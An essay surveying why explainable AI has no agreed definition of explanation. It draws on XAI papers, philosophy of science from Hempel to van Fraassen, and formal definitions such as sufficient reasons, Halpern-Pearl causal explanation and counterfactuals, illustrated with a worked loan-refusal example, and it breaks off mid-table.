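# Why explanation has no single formal definition for machine learning decisions, and how lists of questions are used instead

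## Machine learning decisions and the rival definitions of explanation

An explanation of a machine learning decision is, loosely, an account that lets a person understand why a computer system produced its output. People ask for such accounts in lending, medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong output can do serious harm. The research field that tries to supply them is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Its researchers have proposed many stricter definitions, some in words and some in mathematics, but none is generally accepted. Some researchers have instead listed the questions that an explanation must answer. Two such lists appeared in 2017, one for decisions under the law and one for planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal.

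### Models, outputs and decisions

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has worked out from examples. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first presented in 2016, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton describes how this usually works. A training algorithm takes a large set of inputs, each paired with its correct output, and returns a model that predicts the output for a new input. The input might be a CT scan, and the output the probability that it shows a tumour.

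Engineers turn a model's prediction into a decision by applying a decision rule, such as a threshold. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 12%, and the bank refuses everyone above 10%. The refusal depends on both the model's estimate and the threshold the bank's managers chose, and an applicant who asks why the bank refused her may want either explained. Many models instead output a category directly, such as "approve" or "refuse", in which case the output is the decision.

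A *factor* is an input to a decision that has a name a person understands, such as income, age or the number of late payments. An input such as the brightness of one pixel in a scan is hardly a factor.

Consider a lender whose system looks at three factors and follows this rule:

> Approve if (income is at least $40,000 and there are no arrears) or savings are at least $50,000.

Arrears are overdue payments. Two people apply.

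| Applicant | Income | Arrears | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $30,000 | one | $10,000 | refused |
| Ben | $45,000 | none | $10,000 | accepted |

Real credit models use more inputs than this, though some are also simple in form. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, a method built on a weighted sum of the inputs. The company gives interpretability as one reason.

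Ana will probably want to know why the lender refused her, while a regulator is more likely to want to know how the lender treats applicants in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the first kind of explanation local and the second global. A *local explanation* covers one decision, and their example is a rejected loan application. A *global explanation* covers the patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole. An auditor looking for bias needs a global explanation, as does a scientist who has trained a model on galaxies and hopes to learn how they form.

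The global explanation of the lender's system fits on one line, and Ana could work out her own case from it. Few systems can be explained so briefly. For large models, researchers often settle for local explanations, which do not always hold beyond the input they explain. Saliency maps, a popular kind for images, highlight the pixels that would most change the output if altered. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

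### Access, interpretability and explanation

Ana could ask to see the lender's code. If the lender agreed, she would have *transparency* in the sense of access to the internals. She would need little else if the code were a one-line rule, but access alone explains very little about a large model. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that disclosing every parameter and operation in a neural network always gives a complete account of it. ResNet, an image-classification network, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on each image. Reading them would not tell anyone why the network had labelled a picture "dog".

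Explanation is also possible without access. A loan officer could truthfully tell Ana why the lender refused her and still keep the code secret. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar distinction between merely providing information and being able to probe the reasoning behind an outcome.

Most practitioners seem to use *interpretability* to mean that a person can follow how the model itself works. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants tied interpretability to a model's internals, and 10 of 15 tied explainability to its outputs, regardless of how the model works inside. For each term, a third of the participants did not share the majority's usage, which is a lot of disagreement over a field's two central terms.

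Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that even an interpretable model's predictions need explaining. They study decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests on the inputs and which most researchers regard as a prime example of interpretability. The path a case takes through the tree, which a person would naturally read off as the explanation, can contain any number of tests that were unnecessary for the prediction, and a human reader will mostly fail to spot them. So even when the whole model is visible, someone still has to work out which inputs mattered in a given case, and they propose that a program do it.

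### What the published definitions pick out

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or to present it "in understandable terms". This definition is based on a person's understanding, but it leaves open what it means to "explain", and they write that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They also observe that researchers had mostly been relying on some version of "you'll know it when you see it".

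Gilpin and colleagues distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable". They judge an explanation on two scales, interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for the user and uses vocabulary the user finds meaningful. It is complete if it accurately describes how the system operates, and it is more complete the more situations in which it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour. Improving an explanation on one scale tends to weaken it on the other, as the ResNet case shows. They call a system explainable only if it is both interpretable and complete, so every explainable model is interpretable, but not every interpretable model is explainable.

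Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that most of the field uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model needs no second model, because its designers have restricted its form so that people can use it directly. Rudin wants researchers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and to stop calling the imitations explanations. She thinks "summaries of predictions" would be a more honest name.

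Rudin's main reason is a lack of *faithfulness*, or agreement between an explanation of a model and what the model does. For example, a model might use only age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in Rudin's datasets, so a second model could imitate the first quite accurately by using race. Someone who used the second model to explain the first would conclude that the first predicts a man's arrest because he is black. This explanation would fit the first model's outputs but misdescribe how it computes them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

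Rudin also argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. This argument works against imitations meant to replace the whole model. It is much weaker against local explanations, because a statement about one decision can be true without reproducing the entire model.

These usages differ on whether a short list of rules that agrees with a neural network on 90% of inputs counts as an explanation. For Rudin, it is not properly an explanation. For Gilpin and colleagues, it is an explanation with good interpretability and middling completeness. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, the answer would depend on whether the people concerned understand it. The list is also nearly a textbook example of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 definition of an explanation as an "interpretable approximation" of a complex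 model.

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects that definition along with those of eleven other sources. The entries disagree even about what sort of thing an explanation is. The philosopher David Lewis defines it as an act, in which someone who knows part of an event's causal history tries to pass that knowledge on. Lundberg and Lee define it as a model, Montavon and colleagues as a set of features that contributed to a decision, and Dam and colleagues as the degree to which a person can understand the reasons for a decision. Biran and Cotton use nearly the same words as Dam and colleagues, but to define interpretation.

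Labels also get swapped when papers cite one another's definitions. Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, compare several of these definitions and conclude that there is no agreement on a specific one. They present a phrase about summarising the reasons for a system's behaviour as Gilpin and colleagues' account of an interpretable model, but Gilpin and colleagues wrote it about explainability.

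Interpretability has no agreed definition either. Rudin holds that it varies with the domain, so there can never be a single definition. Sparsity (using few inputs), for example, helps in some fields but not in others. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as a feature of a model's mathematical form, independent of the data and of domain knowledge. These positions cannot both be right about the same property, so they probably concern two different properties with the same name.

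### Lipton's complaint

Papers often called algorithms interpretable without defining the word. In an early paper on the problem, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton considered two possible reasons. Either everyone agreed on the meaning and nobody had bothered to write it down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas.

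He distinguishes transparency, which requires some understanding of how the model works and not just access to it, from post hoc explanations, which people produce after the fact and which may not reveal the mechanism. He then divides transparency into three kinds. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each part has an intuitive meaning, such as a test in a decision tree that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it settles on a unique solution.

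The division matters because a claim can be true under one definition and false under another. Many researchers assume that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and that neural networks are not, and this is true of algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with many thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to step through. The decomposability of linear models is also doubtful. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity, so an intuitive reading of that weight on its own may be worthless.

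In a shorter piece, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) extended the complaint to critics of the field, who often reply that human decisions are not interpretable either but also fail to say which sense they mean. People can give reasons for what they do, but nobody can step through the workings of a brain. In both pieces, Lipton argues that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first define it. Few seem to have followed this advice. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the two terms interchangeably.

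### A circle of definitions

Palacio and colleagues add the criticism that many of the definitions are circular. In the dictionaries they checked, most entries for "interpretation" rely on "explanation". Cambridge, for example, has "an explanation or opinion of what something means". Combining definitions from the research literature can also create a circle. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain, while Lundberg and Lee define an explanation as an interpretable approximation. Neither definition is circular alone, but a reader who combines them learns nothing about what either word means.

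Palacio and colleagues break the circle by defining explanation without reference to interpretation. They begin with facts about a model that nobody disputes, such as the values of its parameters. Explanation is the process of describing such facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them, and interpretation is the assignment of meaning to the result. Both definitions therefore depend on the notion of understanding, which Palacio and colleagues do not define, although they criticize other authors for leaving it undefined.

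### Two views of the missing definition

Palacio and colleagues regard the lack of an agreed definition as a gap they want to fill, and research on adversarial attacks (tiny alterations to an image that make a classifier go wrong) offers a precedent. Researchers in that field at first had no shared definition of an attack, and many of the proposed defences soon failed. They now try to state their assumptions explicitly. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise point to fairness and privacy, where formal criteria led to much rigorous research.

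There is also evidence that few researchers have tried to define explainability formally, which would help explain why they have not agreed on a definition. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% contained any formal definition of what explainability was supposed to achieve. These percentages are approximate because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

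Other recent work suggests that trying harder to find one general definition would not be enough. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, say that earlier definitions failed because they ignored context. They define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of a thing, and requires the person's group, the context and the goal to be specified. Both definitions leave such details open, so neither can be used to judge a particular explanation until someone fills them in. An explanation that satisfies Ana, the *asker* (the person who requests and receives the explanation), may not satisfy the regulator or the engineer who maintains the lender's system.

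So is the lack of an agreed definition a gap that better research will fill, or is it a consequence of what explanation is?

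## Explanation as an answer to a question

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute decades before machine learning researchers did. In the middle of the twentieth century, many of them hoped to define explanation by its logical form alone, regardless of who was asking, but counterexamples to the leading definition accumulated. In 1980, Bas van Fraassen proposed that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that people can use the same words to ask different questions in different contexts.

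### Hempel's covering-law model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out the leading definition, which philosophers now call the covering-law model. On their account, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the puzzling event and whose premises state general laws and particular conditions. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury dips before it rises. The laws describe how much glass and mercury expand when heated and how poorly glass conducts heat. The conditions are that the tube is glass, contains mercury and is now in hot water. It follows that the glass expands first, so the mercury drops, and that the mercury then expands more than the glass did, so it rises.

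An explanation has to meet four conditions:

1. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered a weaker fourth condition, that the evidence strongly supports the premises. They rejected it because new evidence could then make a correct explanation incorrect. They preferred to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

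None of the four conditions refers to the person asking. They also don't separate explanation from prediction, which has the same form and differs only in being deduced before the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that Hempel knew an account can enlighten a physicist and baffle everyone else. He thought this was a fact about audiences, and that explanation had a core notion that did not depend on them.

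The lender's rule can stand in for a law of nature. Together, the rule and Ana's three figures entail that the lender refuses her. By Hempel's standard, this deduction explains the refusal equally well to Ana, the regulator and the engineer.

### The flagpole

Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 metres long. In general, if *h* is the height, *s* the length of the shadow and θ the angle of the sun:

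> s = h / tan θ, and therefore h = s × tan θ

The first equation lets us derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, which seems to explain why the shadow is that long. The second lets us derive the pole's height from the shadow's length. This derivation uses the same law and true premises, so it meets all four conditions, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 10 metres long. In *Causality and Explanation*, Wesley Salmon credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger.

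Salmon also found that a deduction can include facts that don't help explain its conclusion. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not why he doesn't get pregnant. The same problem arises in Ana's case. The lender refuses everyone who has an income below $40,000, an overdue payment and savings below $50,000. Ana meets all three conditions, so her refusal follows. But the lender would have refused her for her income and savings even if she had never missed a payment.

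One objection to Hempel's conditions was that they let later events explain earlier ones. Hempel replied that later events sometimes do. A ray of light that travels from A to B through two materials takes the quickest path, so its arrival at B helps to explain why it passed through a point C on the way. Salmon answered that the wave theory of light gives a better explanation. The light spreads out widely and the waves that miss C cancel, so the explanation doesn't need a later event. Adolf Grünbaum, who also defended Hempel, thought the flagpole example showed only how people use the word "explain", which was not what he wanted to know.

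Salmon thought the problem was that Hempel had left out causes. The flagpole causes its shadow, but not the other way around. Hempel was unwilling to build causation into the definition because he considered it at least as obscure as explanation and hoped to account for it through laws. But the flagpole example suggests that laws are not enough to account for causation either.

### Van Fraassen's three parts

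Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, argues that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and that philosophers went wrong by looking for a relation between only a theory and a fact. Context matters because an explanation answers a why-question, and context determines which question someone has asked.

A why-question has three parts:

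- The *topic* is the proposition that the asker wants explained.
- The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. Only the topic is true.
- The *relevance relation* determines what sort of thing can count as a reason.

Van Fraassen writes the question as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P and A are true and the other members of X are false, and it counts as an answer only if A bears the relation R to P and X. The word "because" means only that A is relevant in this way.

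The theory also covers questions that deserve no answer. A why-question arises only if the people talking already accept that the topic is true and its alternatives are false, and have not ruled out every possible reason. For example, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if both have it.

To deal with the flagpole, van Fraassen tells a story about a tower that casts its shadow over a terrace. The owner says he built it 175 feet tall in 1930 to honour Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 that year. In his account, the height explains the shadow. The housemaid says he had killed a woman he loved and vowed that the shadow would cover the terrace where he first told her he loved her. He built the tower tall enough to do this, so the shadow now seems to explain the height. Van Fraassen concludes that the direction of explanation depends on context.

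This is the weakest part of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics replied that the owner's wish for a long shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. The wish came before the tower and helped cause it. If they are right, the story contains two ordinary causal explanations and the asymmetry remains.

### Why did the lender refuse Ana?

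The contrast class works much better. The topic is that the lender refused Ana, and the relevance relation can be the one between a decision and the factors that determine it. Suppose a third applicant, Carla, has the same income and overdue payment as Ana but has savings of $60,000, and the lender accepts her.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than accept her? | Her savings are below $50,000, and her income is below $40,000 (or: and she has arrears) |
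| Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than Ben? | Her income is lower than his and she has arrears |
| Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than Carla? | She has less in savings |

Savings fully answer the question about Carla, but they don't answer the question about Ben, because he has exactly as much in the bank as Ana. When Ana asks "Why did you refuse me?", she could mean any of these three questions.

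Some philosophers doubt that contrasts add anything. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that a contrastive question, properly understood, should be equivalent to a question about a plain proposition. For instance, asking why the lender refused Ana rather than Ben would be the same as asking why it refused Ana and accepted Ben. In practice the two questions are not quite interchangeable. We need Ana's low savings as a premise to deduce that the lender refused her and accepted Ben, but a good answer to the contrastive question leaves them out because Ben's savings are equally low.

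The relevance relation can change too. Van Fraassen's example is "Why does the blood circulate?", which can be answered by saying that the heart pumps it or that the body needs oxygen. Ana may want to know which factors settled her case, or what the lender hoped to achieve by requiring $40,000, in which case the answer concerns defaults rather than her bank balance. She may also want a justification. Salmon separates "why does" questions, whose answers are facts, from "why should" questions, whose answers are moral judgements, and counts only the first as requests for scientific explanation. An applicant who thinks the rule is unfair is asking the second kind, which a list of factors does not answer.

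Van Fraassen is less confident about how to tell good answers from bad ones. He offers three tests: how likely A is to be true, how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives, and how A compares with other possible answers. The second test can't use everything we know, because we already know that the lender refused Ana, and no answer can make that more certain. We have to set that knowledge aside and keep only part of the background. If that part includes the rule and Ana's savings, "because her income is $30,000" entails the refusal and gets the highest possible score on this test, but if it includes only the rule, the answer does not entail the refusal. Van Fraassen says that context determines which part to keep, and admits that neither he nor anyone else can say much about how.

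For the third test, he borrows a case from Nancy Cartwright. A university admits a lower proportion of women than of men, but each department admits both at about the same rate. The overall gap arises because women tend to apply to the departments that reject more people. Janet applied to history and was rejected. Once we know her department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so "because she applied to history" is a better answer than "because she is a woman". An auditor who looked only at the overall figures would wrongly attribute the rejection to her sex.

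### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that the theory lets in far too much. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By definition, A is relevant to a question if A bears the relation R to the topic and contrast class.
2. The formal theory places no restriction on R.
3. Take any two true propositions, say that the carpet in the lender's office is blue and that the lender refused Ana. Let R be a relation that holds between the first and the second (with its contrast class) and between nothing else.
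4. The question built from this R has a true topic, false alternatives and a true relevant proposition, so it is in perfect order.
5. Its only direct answer is that the lender refused Ana because the carpet is blue.

The same example would work with any two truths, so for any two truths there is a context in which one is the only explanation of the other. Van Fraassen might reply that the carpet is a poor explanation because it does not make refusal more likely than acceptance. But that makes it a bad answer, and we wanted to say that it is not an answer at all.

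Kitcher and Salmon's own example is less artificial. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and takes the relevance relation to be astral influence. The answer describes the positions of the stars and planets on that date. Because the description is true and contradicts nothing we know, Kitcher and Salmon think van Fraassen has no way to reject it.

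They then present van Fraassen with a dilemma. If he leaves the relevance relation unrestricted, any answer can count as an explanation. If he restricts it, he has to accept that some theories have an objective merit beyond fitting the observable facts, namely that they pick out what is really relevant. He holds that pure science aims only to fit the observable facts, so he could hardly welcome this.

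Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen. Following Alan Richardson, they point to a passage in *The Scientific Image* in which accepted science first determines which factors are scientifically relevant, and the asker's interests then select among those. Astrology fails at the first stage, so the right response to the Kennedy question is to reject it, not to grade its answers. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstood the role of context.

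I think this reply works against the astrologer, but it makes the theory much less informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Telling them to use the relevance relations science accepts does not help, because those relations are what they disagree about. A defender can only answer that nobody has a better theory.

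### Restricting relevance to causes

An alternative is to require every explanation to cite causes, an approach Salmon spent much of his career developing. He first tried statistical relevance, on which a factor matters if it changes the probability of the outcome. But different causal structures can produce the same probabilities, so he turned to physical processes that can carry a mark from one place to another, as a moving ball can but a shadow cannot. Christopher Hitchcock objected in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995) that we still cannot tell from a network of such processes which features matter. A cue ball may transfer both momentum and chalk to the ball it hits, but only the momentum explains where that ball goes.

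David Lewis proposes a simpler causal restriction in *Causal Explanation* (1986), where explaining an event means passing on part of its causal history. This history contains everything the event causally depends on, directly or through a chain. A contrast narrows the request to ways in which the actual history differs from the one the alternative would have had. Lewis therefore keeps van Fraassen's contrasts but uses the same causal relevance relation for every question, which rules out the carpet example.

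Limiting explanations to causal history also excludes some useful answers, or at least makes them harder to accommodate. For example, the answer that the lender's rule serves to limit defaults has to be restated as a fact about what the lender's managers wanted when they wrote the rule. The limit still allows a great many answers, since the causal history of the lender's decision to refuse Ana includes her birth and the power supply to the lender's computers.

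Peter Railton handled this abundance by imagining an ideal text that contains everything objectively relevant to an event, an approach Salmon later took up. On this view, a statement is explanatory to the degree that it reduces someone's uncertainty about what is in the text. Relevance is then objective, and the asker's interests affect only which passages she wants to read. Lloyd and Anderson argue that in practice this amounts to van Fraassen's theory, because we can find out what belongs in the text only by consulting the science we accept.

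How much of Hempel's project can be kept depends on whether context can be written down. Once we specify that Ana is asking about the contrast with Ben, and about the factors the rule uses, the answer is the same for every reader. A traditional theorist can accept this, because the contrast only clarifies what needs explaining. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, therefore call a theory thoroughly pragmatic only if some dependence on context remains after the context has been made explicit. Van Fraassen seems to want this stronger claim, but his examples mostly support the weaker one, that an explanation depends on context until the context is specified. The weaker claim is enough to make "the explanation of Ana's refusal" an incomplete description, and some machine learning researchers also argue that the question and the audience belong in the definition of explanation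 itself.

Peter Achinstein also made the speaker part of the definition. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), he treats explaining as an act that someone performs by saying something. Roughly, a speaker explains why the lender refused Ana if he gives an answer he believes is correct, intending to make the refusal understandable by getting his listener to know that the answer is correct. A loan officer who says "you have an overdue payment" may be explaining the refusal or reminding Ana to pay, and the sentence alone does not determine which. It is not obvious how this definition applies to a computer program that prints reasons. Presumably the intention would have to be that of the people who built the program or chose to use it.

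### How people explain things to one another

These theories concern what an explanation is, and philosophers tested them mainly against their own judgements about examples. Psychologists study which explanations people ask for and accept. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, largely because he thought researchers in his field were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He drew four main conclusions, some much better supported than others.

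The first is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the second thing unsaid. Much of the support comes from philosophical arguments like those above and psychological work on how people attribute causes by comparing cases. This is good evidence that contrasts matter, but weaker evidence that every why-question has one. Fox and colleagues' 2017 list for planners includes questions of this form.

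Miller also concludes that people pick one or two causes from a long history and ignore the rest, favouring causes that are unusual or that someone intended. In a well-known related experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a man who died in a road accident on his way home. In one version he had left work at an unusual time, and in the other he had taken an unusual route. Participants then imagined how his family would complete the thought "if only...", and they were more likely to change the time or the route when it was unusual than when it was routine. The experiment measured which events people imagine happening differently, not which explanations they would give, but the two are plausibly close.

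The third conclusion is that explanation is social, meaning that people fit their explanations to what they think the listener already knows. Miller relies heavily on a theory of conversation in which a cooperative speaker says what is relevant and no more than necessary. Ben Slugoski and colleagues (1993) provide some direct evidence. They varied what participants believed their listener knew about a case, and participants tended to mention causes they thought the listener didn't know.

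Miller's last conclusion, which he states cautiously, is that citing probabilities seldom improves an explanation. He supports it partly with the example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. Her teacher says that most of the class got about 50%. This is true and makes her mark less surprising, but she will want to know why the class did badly or, better, what she got wrong. Hempel would have found the teacher's answer more satisfactory, since he later extended his model to statistical laws and held that they explain an event by showing that it was highly probable.

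People do seem to use probabilities when they judge what caused something, even if they do not much like to receive them as the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng (2000) in which people preferred to describe a cause at the level where its presence made the largest difference to the probability of the effect. A bank that tells an applicant her risk of default is 12% has told her something true and relevant, but she will probably ask next why it is 12%.

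## Formal definitions and the different answers they give

Despite the disputes described so far, researchers have written several definitions of explanation that are exact enough for a computer to apply. These definitions give different answers about the same decision, and Ana's refusal is simple enough to show this by hand.

It helps to turn the lender's rule around:

> Refuse if savings are low and (income is low or there are arrears).

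"Low" means below the lender's threshold ($50,000 for savings, $40,000 for income), and Ana falls short on all three counts.

### Sufficient reasons and reversals

A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. "Smallest" means that the guarantee would fail without any one of the values. Ana's refusal has two sufficient reasons:

- {low savings, low income}
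- {low savings, arrears}

Low savings and a low income guarantee a refusal with or without arrears. Low savings alone do not, because the lender accepted Ben, who also has low savings. All three values together also guarantee a refusal, but the value for arrears is unnecessary.

*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) derives both sets from a single formula, called the complete reason. This is the most general condition that guarantees the decision and can be built from the facts of the case using only "and" and "or". Ana's is "low savings and (low income or arrears)". In one of the paper's examples, a neural network recognised a 16 × 16 picture as the digit 0. Three white pixels formed a sufficient reason, so the network would label any picture containing them "0", whatever the other 253 pixels were. This explanation is exact, and it should worry an engineer, but someone who asked why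 the picture counted as a zero would probably expect to hear about its shape.

Darwiche also defines the smallest sets of changes that can reverse a decision. Ana has two such sets, {savings} and {income, arrears}. To reverse the decision, the changes must remove at least one condition from every sufficient reason. Raising her savings does this because low savings are part of both sufficient reasons. Raising only her income leaves {low savings, arrears} in place, so the lender would still refuse her.

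When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, the asker has to say which alternative she has in mind. Suppose a bank can offer a large loan, offer a small loan or decline. A customer offered a small loan could "reverse" the decision by doing something that makes the bank decline her. Darwiche's solution, another form of van Fraassen's contrast class, is to merge "small loan" and "decline" into a single class, so that any reversal leads to the large loan.

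The answer also depends on the vocabulary allowed in explanations. In another of Darwiche's examples, a classifier outputs yes for a 42-year-old with a body mass index of 28. If explanations can use only the classifier's own intervals, the reason is that the person is at least 40 and has an index between 27 and 30. If they can use wider ranges, there are two more general reasons: being at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or being at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

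### Causal explanation and what the asker knows

Unlike the definitions above, the one in *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) depends on what the asker knows. It starts from a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each one that shows how the others determine its value. The equations have a direction, which avoids the flagpole problem. A *context* fixes everything the equations leave open, which in Ana's case means her three figures.

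Let K be the set of contexts that the asker considers possible. X = x, a statement that certain variables have certain values, is an explanation of an outcome relative to K if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every context in K, so the asker already accepts it.
2. In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.
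4. X = x is false in some context in K and true in another, so the asker neither knows it already nor has ruled it out.

Roughly, X = x is a *sufficient cause* of an outcome if both are true and the outcome would have been false had X been different, perhaps with some other variables held at chosen values. Holding other variables fixed matters when either of two causes would be enough alone. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match would burn it down. Without the first match, the forest still burns. But if we assume the second match isn't dropped, the forest burns only if the first one is, so the first match counts as a cause.

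Suppose a loan officer knows the rule and knows that the lender refused Ana, but has not seen her file. He can work out that her savings are low, since otherwise the lender would have accepted her. Three contexts remain: she has a low income, she has arrears, or both. "She has a low income" and "she has arrears" are therefore both explanations. "She has low savings" is not, because the officer already knows it and so it fails condition 4, even though savings appear in both sufficient reasons and are the only factor that can reverse the refusal on its own.

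If Ana knows the rule and her own figures, only one context is left and nothing can meet condition 4. Halpern and Pearl accept that there is then no explanation, because she already knows why the lender refused her. If she knows her figures but not the rule, she needs to hear the rule, whereas the officer needs the file. Halpern and Pearl's more general definition covers her case by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone who knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer, while someone who already knows the risk needs to hear about his job.

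Unlike Hempel, Halpern and Pearl do not require an explanation to be true. It only has to be possible as far as the asker knows, although they say a truth requirement is easy to add. They also allow partial explanations. For example, Victoria's holiday in the Canary Islands does not fully explain her tan if it might have been cloudy there and she might have gone to a tanning salon. If the asker thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it was sunny, the holiday is a partial explanation with "goodness" 0.9.

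Halpern's 2016 revision of the definition requires that setting X to the values x would guarantee the outcome in every context in K. The original had no such requirement, as *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) points out. K can now include contexts in which the outcome does not occur. If an asker considers all eight combinations of Ana's three factors possible, the revised definition gives exactly her two sufficient reasons, so the causal and logical definitions give the same answer here.

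Explanation still depends on what is known. In *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), either lightning or a dropped match explains a forest fire given one state of knowledge, but given another, only the two together explain it. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies the original definition to an image classifier, where a two-fact explanation shrinks to one fact once the asker knows more. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the approach to a more abstract setting and still defines explanation relative to what an agent knows.

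Whether an event has an explanation also depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a television with sound but no picture. The cause may be a faulty tube or something the model does not name. In some states of knowledge, the missing picture has no explanation until a variable for the unnamed cause is added. They compare adding this variable to introducing gods to explain what would otherwise be inexplicable.

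### The nearest counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted explanations that people could act on and that companies could give without revealing how their models work. A *counterfactual* is a statement of what the output would have been if some input had been different. In their example, an applicant learns that the bank denied her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000.

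Many counterfactuals are true of any decision, so they look for the one that changes the inputs least. If f is the model, x the actual input and y′ the output the person wants, the computer searches for a new input x′ that minimises

> λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the actual input. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d they suggest, as a first choice,

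> d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, which is the median of people's distances from the median value of that factor. Dividing by it makes a change count for less on factors where people differ a lot. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few factors, which makes them easier to read.

Ana has two candidate counterfactuals. In the first she has $40,000 more in savings, and in the second she has $10,000 more in income and no arrears. Suppose the MAD for income is $10,000 and clearing her arrears counts as 1, so the second has a distance of 2. If the MAD for savings is $10,000, the first has a distance of 4, and the second is nearer. If the MAD for savings is $40,000, the first has a distance of 1 and is nearer. So Ana's explanation can change because other applicants' savings have changed, even though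 her own figures and the rule are the same.

If more than half of all applicants have no arrears, the median absolute deviation (MAD) for arrears is zero and the formula divides by zero. Someone therefore has to choose a number to use instead, and the value of 1 is arbitrary.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their entrance exam score. One student's predicted grade was slightly above average. They asked what would have made it exactly average:

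| Distance | Grade-point average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
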